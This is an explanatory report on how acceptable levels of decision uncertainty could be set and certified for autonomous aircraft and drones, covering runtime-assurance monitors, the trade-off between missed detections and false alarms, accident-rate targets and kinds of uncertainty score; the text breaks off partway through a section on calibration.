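# Setting and certifying acceptable levels of decision uncertainty for autonomous aircraft

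## What decision uncertainty is and who could set its acceptable level

An autonomous aircraft chooses its own path for some or all of a flight. Most civil examples are drones, small unmanned aircraft that survey crops, inspect structures or deliver parcels while a remote pilot watches over them. The onboard software must choose where to go next many times a minute, and sometimes its measurements are not enough to determine the choice. Decision uncertainty is the doubt or inconsistency in that choice. Engineers can express it as an uncertainty score during flight and have the aircraft or its pilot act once the score passes a fixed threshold. The acceptable level is the amount of decision uncertainty, or the rate of resulting failures, that a responsible party has agreed to tolerate.

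*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem by comparing four simulated flights of a drone towards two box-shaped obstacles. Only the position of the right-hand box differed between flights, and only slightly. In one flight, the drone took a smooth path and kept well clear of the boxes. In another, it swung its nose about and kept changing direction just before the risky area between the boxes, but came through at a safe distance. In a third, it took a smooth path but flew too close to an obstacle. In the fourth, it showed the same swinging and crashed.

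Some of that swinging is normal. This drone has a single forward-facing stereo camera, so it has to turn to survey its surroundings, and when the researchers sorted flights by eye, they discounted occasional early turns as exploration. Someone has to set the acceptable limit somewhere between a brief turn to the side and a minute of turning on the spot.

### From the sensors to the motors

In most autonomous aircraft, sensors measure the surroundings, perception software turns the measurements into a map, planning software picks a path through the map, and control software turns the path into motor commands. The simulated drone ran PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. PX4 computes the next waypoints toward the destination, each a three-dimensional position and a heading, as if there were no obstacles. A separate module, PX4-Avoidance, checks those waypoints against camera and distance-sensor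 readings and replaces any that would bring the drone too close to an obstacle. The autopilot steers for the replacements, the sensors take new measurements, and the cycle repeats, so the drone swings from side to side when successive replacements alternate between left and right.

Uncertainty can enter at every stage. Low sun can dazzle a camera. A perception network trained on pictures of brick walls may misjudge a glass one, which is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data used to train and test the system. If two routes around a building are almost equally good, a tiny change in the measurements can change the planner's choice. A gust may push the aircraft off a path that was sound when the planner chose it.

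Researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world or in the sensors, such as gusts or image noise. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, as when the training images contained no glass. If epistemic uncertainty caused an alarm, the developer can reduce it with more training data. More data won't make the wind less random, so aleatoric uncertainty calls for a better sensor, a wider margin around obstacles or a rule against flying in strong wind.

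The border between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could do better than chance at predicting a toss, the usual example of pure randomness. More generally, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can sometimes explain what another model treats as noise. For example, a planner with a wind model can partly predict gusts behind a tower block that would be random to a planner without one. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way split itself contains contradictions. The split still works as a rough guide to remedies, but it would be a poor basis for two separate legal limits.

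### Internal doubt and visible inconsistency

Decision uncertainty may mean internal doubt or visible inconsistency, and this second distinction has more effect on what a threshold can catch. Internal doubt is a quantity inside the software, such as a perception network's 55% probability that the gap between the boxes is clear. (If the network is well calibrated, such gaps turn out clear 55 times in 100.) Visible inconsistency appears in the output commands, so an observer can measure it without opening up the software. Khatiri and colleagues chose visible inconsistency, defining decision uncertainty as the likelihood that the control system takes "inconsistent, unsteady, or even contradicting control decisions" within a short time or a particular stretch of the mission.

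A drone's internal uncertainty often does not show in how it flies, because planning and control software typically ignores the uncertainty that the perception software has computed. If the perception software estimates a 55% chance that a gap is clear but passes on only "gap clear", the planner sends the drone straight ahead with smooth commands. The planner can also switch back and forth between two equally good routes when perception uncertainty is low for every obstacle. In one set of 542 simulated flights, Khatiri and colleagues found that 43 of the 166 hesitant flights stayed safe, while 15 of the 138 unsafe flights showed no visible hesitation. No threshold on visible inconsistency would have caught those 15 flights.

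### What a threshold trades away

In flight, a runtime monitor compares the uncertainty score with the threshold. When the score rises above the threshold, a recovery function can take over and switch the aircraft to a simpler behaviour, such as holding position or landing. The monitor can fail through a missed detection, where the score stays below the threshold in a dangerous situation, or a false alarm, where the score rises above it when there is no danger.

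Suppose a developer has 100 reference flights, that is, recorded or simulated flights from which to set a threshold. Ten of them ran into danger and 90 did not. The score measures visible inconsistency and runs from 0 to 1. With invented but plausible figures, three possible thresholds might perform like this:

| Threshold | Dangerous flights caught | Missed detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
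| 0.2 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 7 of 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 4 of 10 | 6 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, and the flight data alone cannot determine the right balance. If one missed detection does as much harm as 20 false alarms, 0.2 is the best of the three thresholds. If it does as much harm as five, the best is 0.4, and if it does as much as two, the best is 0.6. Even a threshold of 0.2 misses one dangerous flight, because the commands on that flight were smooth.

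False alarms make up a larger share of alarms in service than in testing, because researchers deliberately include many dangerous flights in test sets. If danger arises on only one flight in 1,000, then over 10,000 flights a threshold of 0.4 catches seven of the ten dangerous ones and raises 888 false alarms, assuming that the rates from the reference flights carry over. Each false alarm may mean an undelivered parcel or an unplanned landing, which is itself hazardous in the wrong place. Khatiri and colleagues accepted some extra false alarms in order to miss fewer hesitant flights, which was reasonable for a research prototype in a simulator, but a delivery company might well choose differently.

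### No agreed normal level

Khatiri and colleagues had to make that choice themselves because, they wrote, there was "no established standard or guideline" on the normal or accepted level of decision uncertainty for unmanned aircraft.

Little appears to have changed by December 2026. The American National Standards Institute's *Gaps Progress Report* (2025), which tracks work on missing drone standards, still listed a much wider gap in November 2025: neither regulation nor existing standards supported fully autonomous flight. Two projects on its list are related to decision uncertainty. UL 4601 is a planned standard for evaluating autonomous unmanned aircraft. Its developer, UL Standards & Engagement, was still forming a committee at the time and planned to start work in January 2026. ISO's draft 25132 sorts drones into six levels of autonomy according to how human and machine divide the work,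 but it would not set how uncertain the machine may be.

Standards for AI more broadly are also unfinished. *WG-114*, the artificial intelligence working group of the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, is drafting ED-324, a document on developing and assuring machine-learning systems for aviation, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The project whose title comes closest to this topic is ISO/IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, an international project that covers AI in general. Its catalogue entry lists an early stage of work, dated August 2024. According to BSI, the British standards body, the document would define terms, describe the available approaches and set requirements for quantifying uncertainty. Based on that outline, it would help developers measure uncertainty properly, but someone else would still have to decide how much is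 acceptable.

Regulators have only proposed rules and guidance so far. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first AI rules proposed by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and that as of September 2026 the agency had not yet responded to the public comments. A draft guidance paper (EASA, 2026) extends to operations in which the human is remote or absent.

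### Who could set the level

If there is no standard, the developer sets the acceptable level, and nobody knows the system better. A developer can fly or simulate many reference flights, record the score during normal operation, and set the threshold at a level ordinary flights seldom reach. But this method depends heavily on the choice of flights. The PX4 simulations had no wind and no moving obstacles, so they cannot show what a normal score would be on a gusty day with birds nearby. Developers can use flight data to measure how unusual a score is, but not to decide how much danger people on the ground should bear. A developer who sells drones also has a commercial reason to prefer few alarms.

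The operator, meaning the company or person who flies the aircraft, knows things the developer cannot, such as what lies beneath a flight. Over empty farmland, a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a missed detection may destroy only the drone. Over a school, a missed detection could hurt people. The operator also has to handle the alarms every day. Khatiri and colleagues mention remote pilots who may each watch up to 20 flights at once; with the invented figures above, a threshold of 0.4 would give such a pilot nearly two false alarms in every round of 20 flights. But operators usually lack insight into the score. Someone who raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 to reduce alarms may not know how many more detections will be missed.

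A standards body or regulator could instead fix the level for everyone, which would take the decision away from parties with a stake in it and let outsiders compare aircraft. But a score of 0.3 from one developer's monitor has no fixed relation to 0.3 from another's, so it would make more sense to apply a common limit to the rate of missed detections or failures, or to the method of setting the threshold, than to the score. *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying AI-controlled machines through explicit measurements of this general sort, with uncertainty quantification as its example. It is a research proposal that no authority has to follow.

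These parties can share the work, but sharing it can separate responsibility from control. Eding Yi, an academic adviser at the University of Hong Kong, argues in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that the ability to make a decision differs from the right to make it, and that a person may be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome. An operator who is responsible for a drone but cannot see or change its threshold is in that position.

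The kind of permission an aircraft needs also affects who can set the threshold. A type certificate is an authority's approval of an aircraft design, and it covers the aircraft the manufacturer builds to that design. An operational authorisation is an authority's permission for a named operator to fly a defined operation, such as one model of drone on certain routes below a certain height. If the threshold is part of the approved design, an operator cannot change it on its own, and a manufacturer who wants a new value may have to justify it to the authority. If it is part of the operator's procedures, it can differ from site to site within the terms of the authorisation.

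The documents behind these permissions differ in force. A law is binding and often states a required result without prescribing how to reach it. A means of compliance is a method the authority accepts for showing that an applicant has met the law, and an applicant can often propose another. An industry standard is a technical document that a body such as ASTM International publishes after companies and other experts have agreed on it. It is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an authority's decision gives it force. ASTM developed its *Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software Used in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) because industry and civil aviation authorities wanted a means of compliance for drone software, particularly where conventional methods might require more than the risk of the flight justifies. An acceptable level of decision uncertainty could be set the same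 way. A committee would propose a limit, and an authority would accept it as one way of meeting a general safety rule, without the law itself specifying a number.

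## Working out how strict the threshold must be

In the earlier example, the choice among thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 depended on how much harm a missed detection does compared with a false alarm. A developer can replace much of that guesswork with a calculation. Given what the aircraft does when the score reaches the threshold and how many accidents are tolerable, the developer can calculate the largest share of dangerous situations that the monitor may miss. The calculation works whether decision uncertainty means internal doubt or visible inconsistency, because it uses the score only to detect danger.

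### What the aircraft does at the threshold

When a drone's uncertainty crosses the threshold, the drone can hold position, land where it is, return to its launch point, switch to a simpler controller or call a pilot. None of these is always safe. Holding position drains the battery, and a fixed-wing drone can only circle. Landing is safe in a field but not on a motorway. The return flight may depend on the same camera that caused the uncertainty.

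The response also determines how early the alarm must come. Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second and must stay at least 5 metres away from it. If the software takes half a second to raise the alarm and start braking, the drone travels 5 metres in that time. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 12.5 metres, so the alarm must come at least 22.5 metres from the wall. A threshold that the score doesn't reach until 15 metres is too high, even if it gives few false alarms. If the drone instead calls a pilot who needs five more seconds to react, the alarm must come at least 72.5 metres from the wall.

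*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the same point with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it is not safe, because it can no longer stop. The paper counts a state as safe only if the controller can keep obeying the rule from then on, within the limits of the brakes. A developer therefore cannot work out where safety ends before choosing the response.

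A call to a human can also go unanswered. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned the student, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times, without effect. Then an automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

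### Runtime assurance

That rescue used a design that engineers call runtime assurance. A component that developers can verify monitors one that they cannot, which in the F-16 was the human pilot, and takes control from it when necessary.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets out the design with drones in mind. It centres on a complex function, which is any software or hardware that has not gone through aviation's accepted design checks, such as a neural network that picks the flight path. An input manager checks incoming data for impossible or inconsistent values. A safety monitor watches the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both. A switch passes on commands from one source at a time, normally the complex function. When the monitor detects that the threshold has been crossed, it selects a recovery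 function, and the switch passes on that function's commands instead. Control can return to the complex function once its behaviour is acceptable again. A human may act as the complex function or a recovery function.

ASTM distinguishes the threshold from the limit it protects. The limit marks where the aircraft stops being safe, like the 5 metres from the wall, and the threshold lies inside it, like the 22.5 metres. Between the two, a recovery function controls the aircraft. It may return the aircraft to normal flight, or it may keep control and stay within the limit. If the aircraft goes past the limit, the runtime assurance has failed. Designers must measure and allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and ensure that switching between controllers causes no harmful jolt.

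They must also work out where the protection exists. Let D_M be the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and D_RF the set in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The protection covers only the overlap:

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF

If a drone's monitor works day and night but its landing function needs daylight, the drone is protected only during the day. ASTM does not allow designers to rely on the system at night.

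ASTM gives no figure for how strict the threshold should be. It recommends a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate and leaves the designer to write that rate into the specification. It also sets no maximum rate of missed detections, although the monitor, switch and recovery functions must all meet the level of assurance required by a safety assessment.

An uncertainty score fits this design less well than a distance does. An aircraft can measure its distance from a wall with a sensor that is independent of the neural network. But if the score is the network's confidence in its own output, it comes from the component that needs supervision. An input manager can check that 0.55 is a valid probability, but not whether that confidence is justified.

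### Monitors on a taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how the avionics company Collins Aerospace applied the 2017 edition of the standard to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Three monitors estimated the same distance by conventional means: one from GPS velocity, one by detecting the painted line with ordinary image processing, and one from inertial sensors. The system relied on whichever monitor had the highest confidence at the time.

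The monitors could let the aircraft continue, slow it down or halt it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitor's uncertainty to fall, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on the runway. To provoke mistakes, the team ran one network, trained only on morning images, at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon images, at noon. In both runs the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer reports no failure rates, so the runs show that the design can work but not how reliably it does.

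A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data. It was the closest thing in the system to an uncertainty score, and Cofer gave it a smaller role than the other monitors. It helped the aircraft resume after slowing or halting.

### Objections to relying on a monitor

A taxiing aircraft has an unusually good fallback because it can brake. Even so, stopping on a runway may not be safe, and needless stops disrupt airlines and air traffic controllers. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) doubted that other aircraft would have such a simple option, and thought that finding a way to a safe state might be the hardest part of the operation. Their report came out of a project that EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of neural-network avionics, finished in 2021.

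They also doubted that the monitor could stay simple. It would have to recognise another vehicle that had strayed onto the runway, for example, which may be as hard as anything the supervised system does. If the monitor has to be that complex, they argued, developers will probably get a more reliable aircraft by putting the effort into the main system. In his slides, Cofer also questions whether monitors and backups can really be easier to verify than the network.

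Switching between controllers adds hazards, because a monitor and a second controller can interact with the first in unforeseen ways. Cima and colleagues warned that the combination might be harder to analyse than the original and could even be less safe. They cited Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as failures of this kind of arrangement, triggered by maintenance and safety tests. Even a perfect monitor would not make the main system do its job, since a drone whose planner failed every ten minutes would have to land every ten minutes.

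Cima and colleagues preferred to use evidence from the network's training data and development to put an upper bound on its average error rate. A detector of out-of-distribution inputs would run alongside the network and undergo the same statistical scrutiny. Daedalean had an interest in this approach because it was bringing neural-network avionics to market, but the objections do not depend on that interest.

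In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) saw compelling evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation. For the most critical functions, however, current processes would require the monitor to detect every failure of the learned component under all operating conditions, and they thought it unclear whether this was achievable. Many detectors of out-of-distribution inputs are themselves learned. Uncertainty thresholds can miss failures because a network can be confident but wrong when its inputs differ from its training data. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating the engineering of mission-critical systems, also notes that uncertainty estimates degrade under such a shift, which is when an independent check matters most.

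### Replies and the current edition

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the revision of the standard, which they worked on. They say that if the aircraft has no safe state to fall back on in some conditions, the developer must either build a recovery function for those conditions or forbid flight in them. Forbidding flight shrinks the operational design domain, possibly until the aircraft is useless, but it keeps the aircraft from flying unprotected.

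A monitor can be far simpler than the system it supervises. The German Aerospace Center designed a cargo drone to fly over unpopulated land, with a monitor that checks whether the aircraft has left its permitted area. If it has, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a town. The monitor needs a trustworthy position and a map, but it does not need a model of how the drone flies. Similarly, the ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 tracks the aircraft's path towards the terrain, not the pilot's reasoning. In slides from after the system reached the F-35 in late 2019, NASA credited it with saving nine lives.

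These replies are convincing where an independent sensor can measure the danger, such as height above known terrain or distance from a boundary. They are weaker for a drone that wavers between two boxes, because the monitor has to infer danger from the planner's uncertainty or hesitation. The rules on switching are also only a partial answer, since they require designers to avoid harmful jolts but don't explain how to find every bad interaction. A developer who relies on an uncertainty score should assume that it will miss some dangers, and work out how many misses are acceptable.

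Cima and colleagues were criticising the 2017 edition of the ASTM standard, which they noted was not recognised by EASA as an acceptable means of compliance. They left open whether a developer might one day earn some credit for a runtime monitor. ASTM approved the current edition in July 2021 and lists it as active. ASTM warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a poor main system, as do Hobbs and colleagues.

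### How many accidents are tolerable

Crewed aviation has long worked backwards from the harm that a failure does to the rate at which it may occur. In the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular on large aeroplanes from the US Federal Aviation Administration, failure conditions fall into five classes. The mildest has no effect on safety. The other four, with the limits that engineers customarily attach to them, are:

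| Class | Typical effect | Tolerable average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly less safety, well within the crew's abilities | Can exceed 1 per 100,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 1 per 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 per 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷) |
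| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹) |

Each rate is an average over a whole fleet. Engineers predict how many times the failure will occur in the life of all aeroplanes of a type, then divide that number by the aeroplanes' total flight hours. The FAA began to use such numbers in 1982 and still treats them as a supplement to engineering judgement. It also prohibits any single failure from being catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. If one wrong decision by a planner could kill everyone on board, a low estimated error rate would not satisfy that rule. The design would need something else to stop the decision from causing a crash.

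Most drones have nobody on board, and one that falls into a field may not hurt anyone, so drone targets count harm to people who have no part in the flight. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where aircraft mainly keep themselves apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates them. These targets are meant to ensure that drones pose no greater risk to third parties than crewed aviation does.

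To convert a target for deaths into a target for crashes, a developer must know what the aircraft will fly over. One respondent to an EASA consultation gave the example of a mid-range risk class in the European drone risk assessment, where it would take about 1,000 losses of control to cause one death. A target of one death per million flight hours would therefore allow one loss of control per 1,000 hours in that class. The same target would allow far fewer over a crowded city.

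Suppose one crash in 100 on a delivery route would kill somebody. The ground target then allows one crash per 10,000 flight hours. Motors, batteries and radio links also cause crashes, so the developer might allot bad decisions a tenth of that allowance, or one crash per 100,000 flight hours. The developer chooses this fraction, which affects the final threshold as much as the official target does.

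### From accident rate to missed detections

The calculation needs four quantities:

- λ is the rate of dangerous situations, meaning those that would end in a crash if nothing intervened.
- m is the probability that the monitor misses such a situation.
- r is the probability that the recovery function fails after a correct alarm.
- T is the tolerable rate of crashes from this cause.

Missed situations cause λm crashes per hour. The monitor catches the rest, λ(1 − m) per hour, but the recovery fails in a fraction r of them, which adds λ(1 − m)r. The total must not exceed the tolerable rate:

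λ[m + (1 − m)r] ≤ T

Rearranging gives the highest missed-detection probability that the developer can accept:

m ≤ (T/λ − r) / (1 − r)

Suppose a dangerous situation arises once per 1,000 flight hours, T is one crash per 100,000 hours, and the recovery function fails 0.2% of the time. T/λ is then 1%, so only one dangerous situation in 100 may end in a crash, and m can be at most about 0.8%. Over a million flight hours, the drone would meet 1,000 dangerous situations. The monitor would miss eight of them and the recovery function would fail in about two more, so the drone would crash ten times, the most that T allows.

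If r reaches 1%, the recovery function's failures use up the whole allowance and no monitor suffices. Lowering the threshold cannot help, because the crashes would happen after correct alarms. A developer in that position needs a better landing function, or has to keep the drone out of trouble more often. With T still at one crash per 100,000 hours, the limits on m are:

| Dangerous situations | r = 0.2% | r = 1% | r = 5% |
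|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 0.8% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 9.8% | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | No monitor needed | No monitor needed | No monitor needed |

The strictest threshold in the earlier example, 0.2, missed 10% of dangerous flights, which is far above the 0.8% limit and slightly above the 9.8% limit. In the simulations by Khatiri and colleagues, about 11% of the unsafe flights showed no visible hesitation. If that share held in service, no threshold on visible inconsistency could meet the 0.8% limit. With r at 0.2%, a score based on visible inconsistency would be good enough only if dangerous situations arose less than about once per 11,000 flight hours.

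The formula also allows a looser threshold over farmland, where T is higher because a crash is less likely to kill someone. Fenn and colleagues criticise a related proposal from the car industry, in which software accepts more uncertainty whenever it judges the current risk to be low. They object that this reduces the margins that airworthiness rules reserve for unforeseen conditions, and that small reductions can add up unnoticed. The software would also have to judge the risk using the same perception that is in doubt. A drone operator can avoid this last problem by using a population map to set the threshold for each route before take-off. The objection about margins is harder to answer, and it is a good reason not to use all of T.

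### Inputs that are usually unknown

The least certain input is often λ. It depends on the planner, the weather and the route, so a figure from one city may be wrong in another. Test flights provide little evidence because dangerous situations are rare. After 3,000 flight hours without one, a developer could be 95% confident that λ is below one per 1,000 hours, but only for flights like those in the test. Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted method for estimating the failure rates of machine-learning components, and in this setting those failures account for a large part of λ.

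Developers can measure r more directly by triggering the recovery function repeatedly. About 1,500 successful trials with no failure would support an r below 0.2% with 95% confidence. But trials usually begin in calm conditions with every sensor working, whereas real alarms come when something is already wrong. For example, low sun that dazzles the planner's camera also impairs a landing function that relies on the same camera. A late alarm also makes recovery harder, so r depends partly on the threshold.

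The missed-detection probability, m, has to apply to a whole dangerous situation, not a single camera image. For example, the monitor might check the score 20 times as a drone approaches an obstacle, with a 50% chance of missing the danger at each check. If the errors were independent, it would miss the danger all 20 times in only about one in a million approaches. But Cima and colleagues point out that a network's errors tend to persist from image to image when it has had little training data for the scene. In the extreme case, all 20 checks give the same answer and m is still 50%.

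An average miss rate can also mislead. If a monitor misses 0.1% of dangerous situations in good light and 7% at dusk, and a tenth of them occur at dusk, it misses 0.79% on average, which just meets the limit in the worked example. But for an operator that makes all its deliveries at dusk, the miss rate m would be 7%.

When the inputs are this uncertain, a developer should put ranges into the formula instead of single values. If λ could plausibly be anywhere from one per 10,000 hours to one per 1,000 hours, the limit on m lies between 0.8% and 9.8%, and a cautious developer would have to design for 0.8%. Better evidence about λ may then help more than a better monitor.

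### Risks from false alarms

So far the formula leaves out crashes that happen because the aircraft reacted when nothing was wrong. Let f be the number of false alarms per flight hour and c the probability that an unnecessary response causes a crash. The condition becomes:

λ[m + (1 − m)r] + fc ≤ T

If there were one false alarm per 100 flight hours, and one in 10,000 of the resulting unnecessary landings ended in a crash, false alarms would add one crash per million flight hours. That is a tenth of the allowance in the worked example, and it lowers the limit on m from 0.8% to 0.7%. The earlier threshold of 0.4 gave 888 false alarms in 10,000 flights. If each flight lasted half an hour and every alarm led to a landing with the same risk, false alarms alone would cause about 1.8 crashes per 100,000 flight hours, nearly double the allowance.

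A stricter threshold raises f, so beyond some point it makes the aircraft more dangerous. Frequent false alarms also add to a pilot's workload, which can slow the response to a real alarm. Rapid switching back and forth is another hazard, and ASTM advises designers to prevent it. One way is to require the score to fall well below the threshold before the complex function takes over again.

False alarms are less disruptive when the first response is mild. The taxiing aircraft slowed down before it halted, and a drone could do the same with two thresholds, a low one for slowing down and a higher one for landing. Slowing down on a false alarm delays the drone by a few seconds and carries little risk in open air, so the lower threshold can be strict. Slowing down also leaves more time to respond if the danger is real. At 5 metres per second instead of 10, the drone approaching the wall could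 brake as late as 10.6 metres away and still keep its distance.

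## Choosing an uncertainty score and testing it

A monitor can meet a strict limit on missed detections without frequent false alarms only if its score rises before nearly every dangerous situation. If the score stays at ordinary levels before a fifth of them, a threshold low enough to catch that fifth would also cause false alarms on many ordinary flights, so developers would need to improve the score before setting the threshold.

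The choice is mostly among five kinds of uncertainty score. Four measure internal uncertainty, usually in the perception software: class probabilities, predicted intervals, disagreement between models, and distance from the training data. The fifth measures visible inconsistency in the commands.

| Score | What it mostly captures | Extra work on board |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | Ambiguity between known classes | Almost none |
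| Predicted intervals | Aleatoric uncertainty on familiar inputs | Small |
| Disagreement between models | Epistemic uncertainty | One more run for each model or sample |
| Distance from the training data | Unfamiliar inputs, which bring epistemic uncertainty | From a few sums per image to a second network |
| Inconsistent commands | Wavering in the planner, whatever the cause | Small |

### Class probabilities

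A network that classifies objects gives each class a raw number, v. The softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(v_i) / Σ_j exp(v_j)

Suppose a traffic detector's raw outputs are 2 for an aeroplane, 1 for a helicopter and 0 for background. These convert to probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The developer could use the 33% probability that the detection is not an aeroplane as the uncertainty score.

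The formula does not guarantee that such a detector is right 67% of the time. Cima and colleagues note that neural networks tended to be well calibrated in 2005, but that larger models and newer training methods had changed this by 2017. Object detectors usually multiply the class probability by the probability that the box contains any object. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues warn that this product often overstates or understates the true uncertainty.

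Softmax also divides the full 100% among the classes the network knows, so an object of an unknown kind still gets a class, sometimes with high confidence. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, faced this problem with a system that identifies which LED someone has connected to an aircraft's electronics. Mistaking another device for an LED could start a fire, so they put an autoencoder in front of the classifier. This network compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The system classifies a device only if the reconstruction is good enough.

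### Predicted intervals

For a quantity such as the position of a runway corner, a network can output a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, training minimises this loss, where y is the true value:

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with σ, and the second penalises a needlessly large σ. If the network is usually off by three pixels in hazy images, the loss is lowest when σ is about three pixels for those images. The score can be σ or the width of an interval such as μ ± 2σ, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

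A developer can add this output to a finished network. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues did so in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) with detectors that locate chosen points in an image. The addition increased computation by 4–16% and left the original predictions unchanged, which matters in aviation because a changed network may need new validation.

The network learns σ from its errors on familiar images, so σ is unreliable when the images are unfamiliar. Klushyn and colleagues, most of whom work for Airbus, applied their method to runway images and tried it on a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas airport. The landing system failed in several frames, and the predicted uncertainty did not consistently rise in those frames.

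### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, for example from different random starting points. The score is the spread of their answers. If M networks give answers y_1 to y_M with mean ȳ, the variance is:

s² = Σ_k (y_k − ȳ)² / (M − 1)

The outputs of the networks in an ensemble tend to agree where training data was plentiful and differ where it was scarce, so their spread reflects epistemic uncertainty. Dropout gives a similar score from one network, which is run several times with different parts randomly switched off.

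Both methods add computing time. If one network takes 20 milliseconds per image, five on the same processor take 100, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers a metre in that time. Zouzou and colleagues consider the extra computing time and the changes to training serious drawbacks for real-time use.

Disagreement also misses errors that the models share. If no training image contained a glass wall, all five networks may take one for open air. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, point out that a network can still fail on an image that lies well inside the operational design domain and causes no disagreement. Networks of different designs may share fewer errors. Zouzou and colleagues compared two runway detectors on the same images and found no clear correlation in how well the two located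 the runway.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach measures how unusual the network's input is, without using the network's answer. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) did this by computing the brightness, colour saturation, entropy (pixel randomness) and amount of edges in each image. They recorded the range of each property in the training images and flagged any new image that fell outside a range. If each range excludes the most extreme 1% of values, for example, the four checks together flag between 1% and 4% of ordinary images. At ten images a second, even 1% means a flag every ten seconds on average, so a monitor needs a rule for combining results from several images before it raises an alarm.

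Four numbers leave out most of what is in an image. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and Cima and colleagues explain that many statistical tests break down with so many dimensions. The developer therefore has to reduce the image to a short description first, using either chosen properties or an autoencoder. An unusual description means that the image is unusual, but some unusual images also have ordinary descriptions. For example, a crane across the flight path may barely change the average brightness. Correcting an image can also hide a problem, since a brightened night image has normal brightness but still lacks the detail of a daytime one.

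Even a perfect measure of how unfamiliar an image is would not fully predict the network's errors, because a network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and get some familiar ones wrong. Dario and colleagues therefore use "out-of-distribution" only to describe the input, and call an image "out of model scope" if the particular network gets it wrong. A monitor for out-of-model-scope images has to use the network's internal values or its output, and developers should test it against the network's actual errors.

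### Inconsistent commands

To measure inconsistency, a developer can count how often the commanded turn reverses direction over the last few seconds. Commanded headings of 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, one second apart, describe a steady turn with no reversals. If the headings are 0°, 20°, −20°, 20° and −20°, there are three reversals. Khatiri and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder to produce their score.

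The score takes time to build up. The three reversals above take four seconds to appear, during which a drone at 10 metres per second covers 40 metres. The drone in the earlier wall example needed its alarm at least 22.5 metres from the wall, so it would have to start wavering at least 62.5 metres away. A small stereo camera may not see the wall from there.

The other weakness of relying on visible inconsistency is that an aircraft can fly smoothly into an obstacle. In the obstacle-avoidance simulations by Khatiri and colleagues, even a monitor that recognised hesitation perfectly would have missed the 11% of unsafe flights that showed none, and raised false alarms on 11% of the safe ones. These figures are close to the best that visible inconsistency could have achieved on those flights, because a real monitor also has to recognise the hesitation, and do so before the danger.

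### Checking calibration

A score that is a probability is calibrated if, for every value p:

P(decision is right | stated confidence = p) = p

A tester groups decisions with similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that proved right. Suppose a drone has judged 200 gaps between obstacles, with these invented results:

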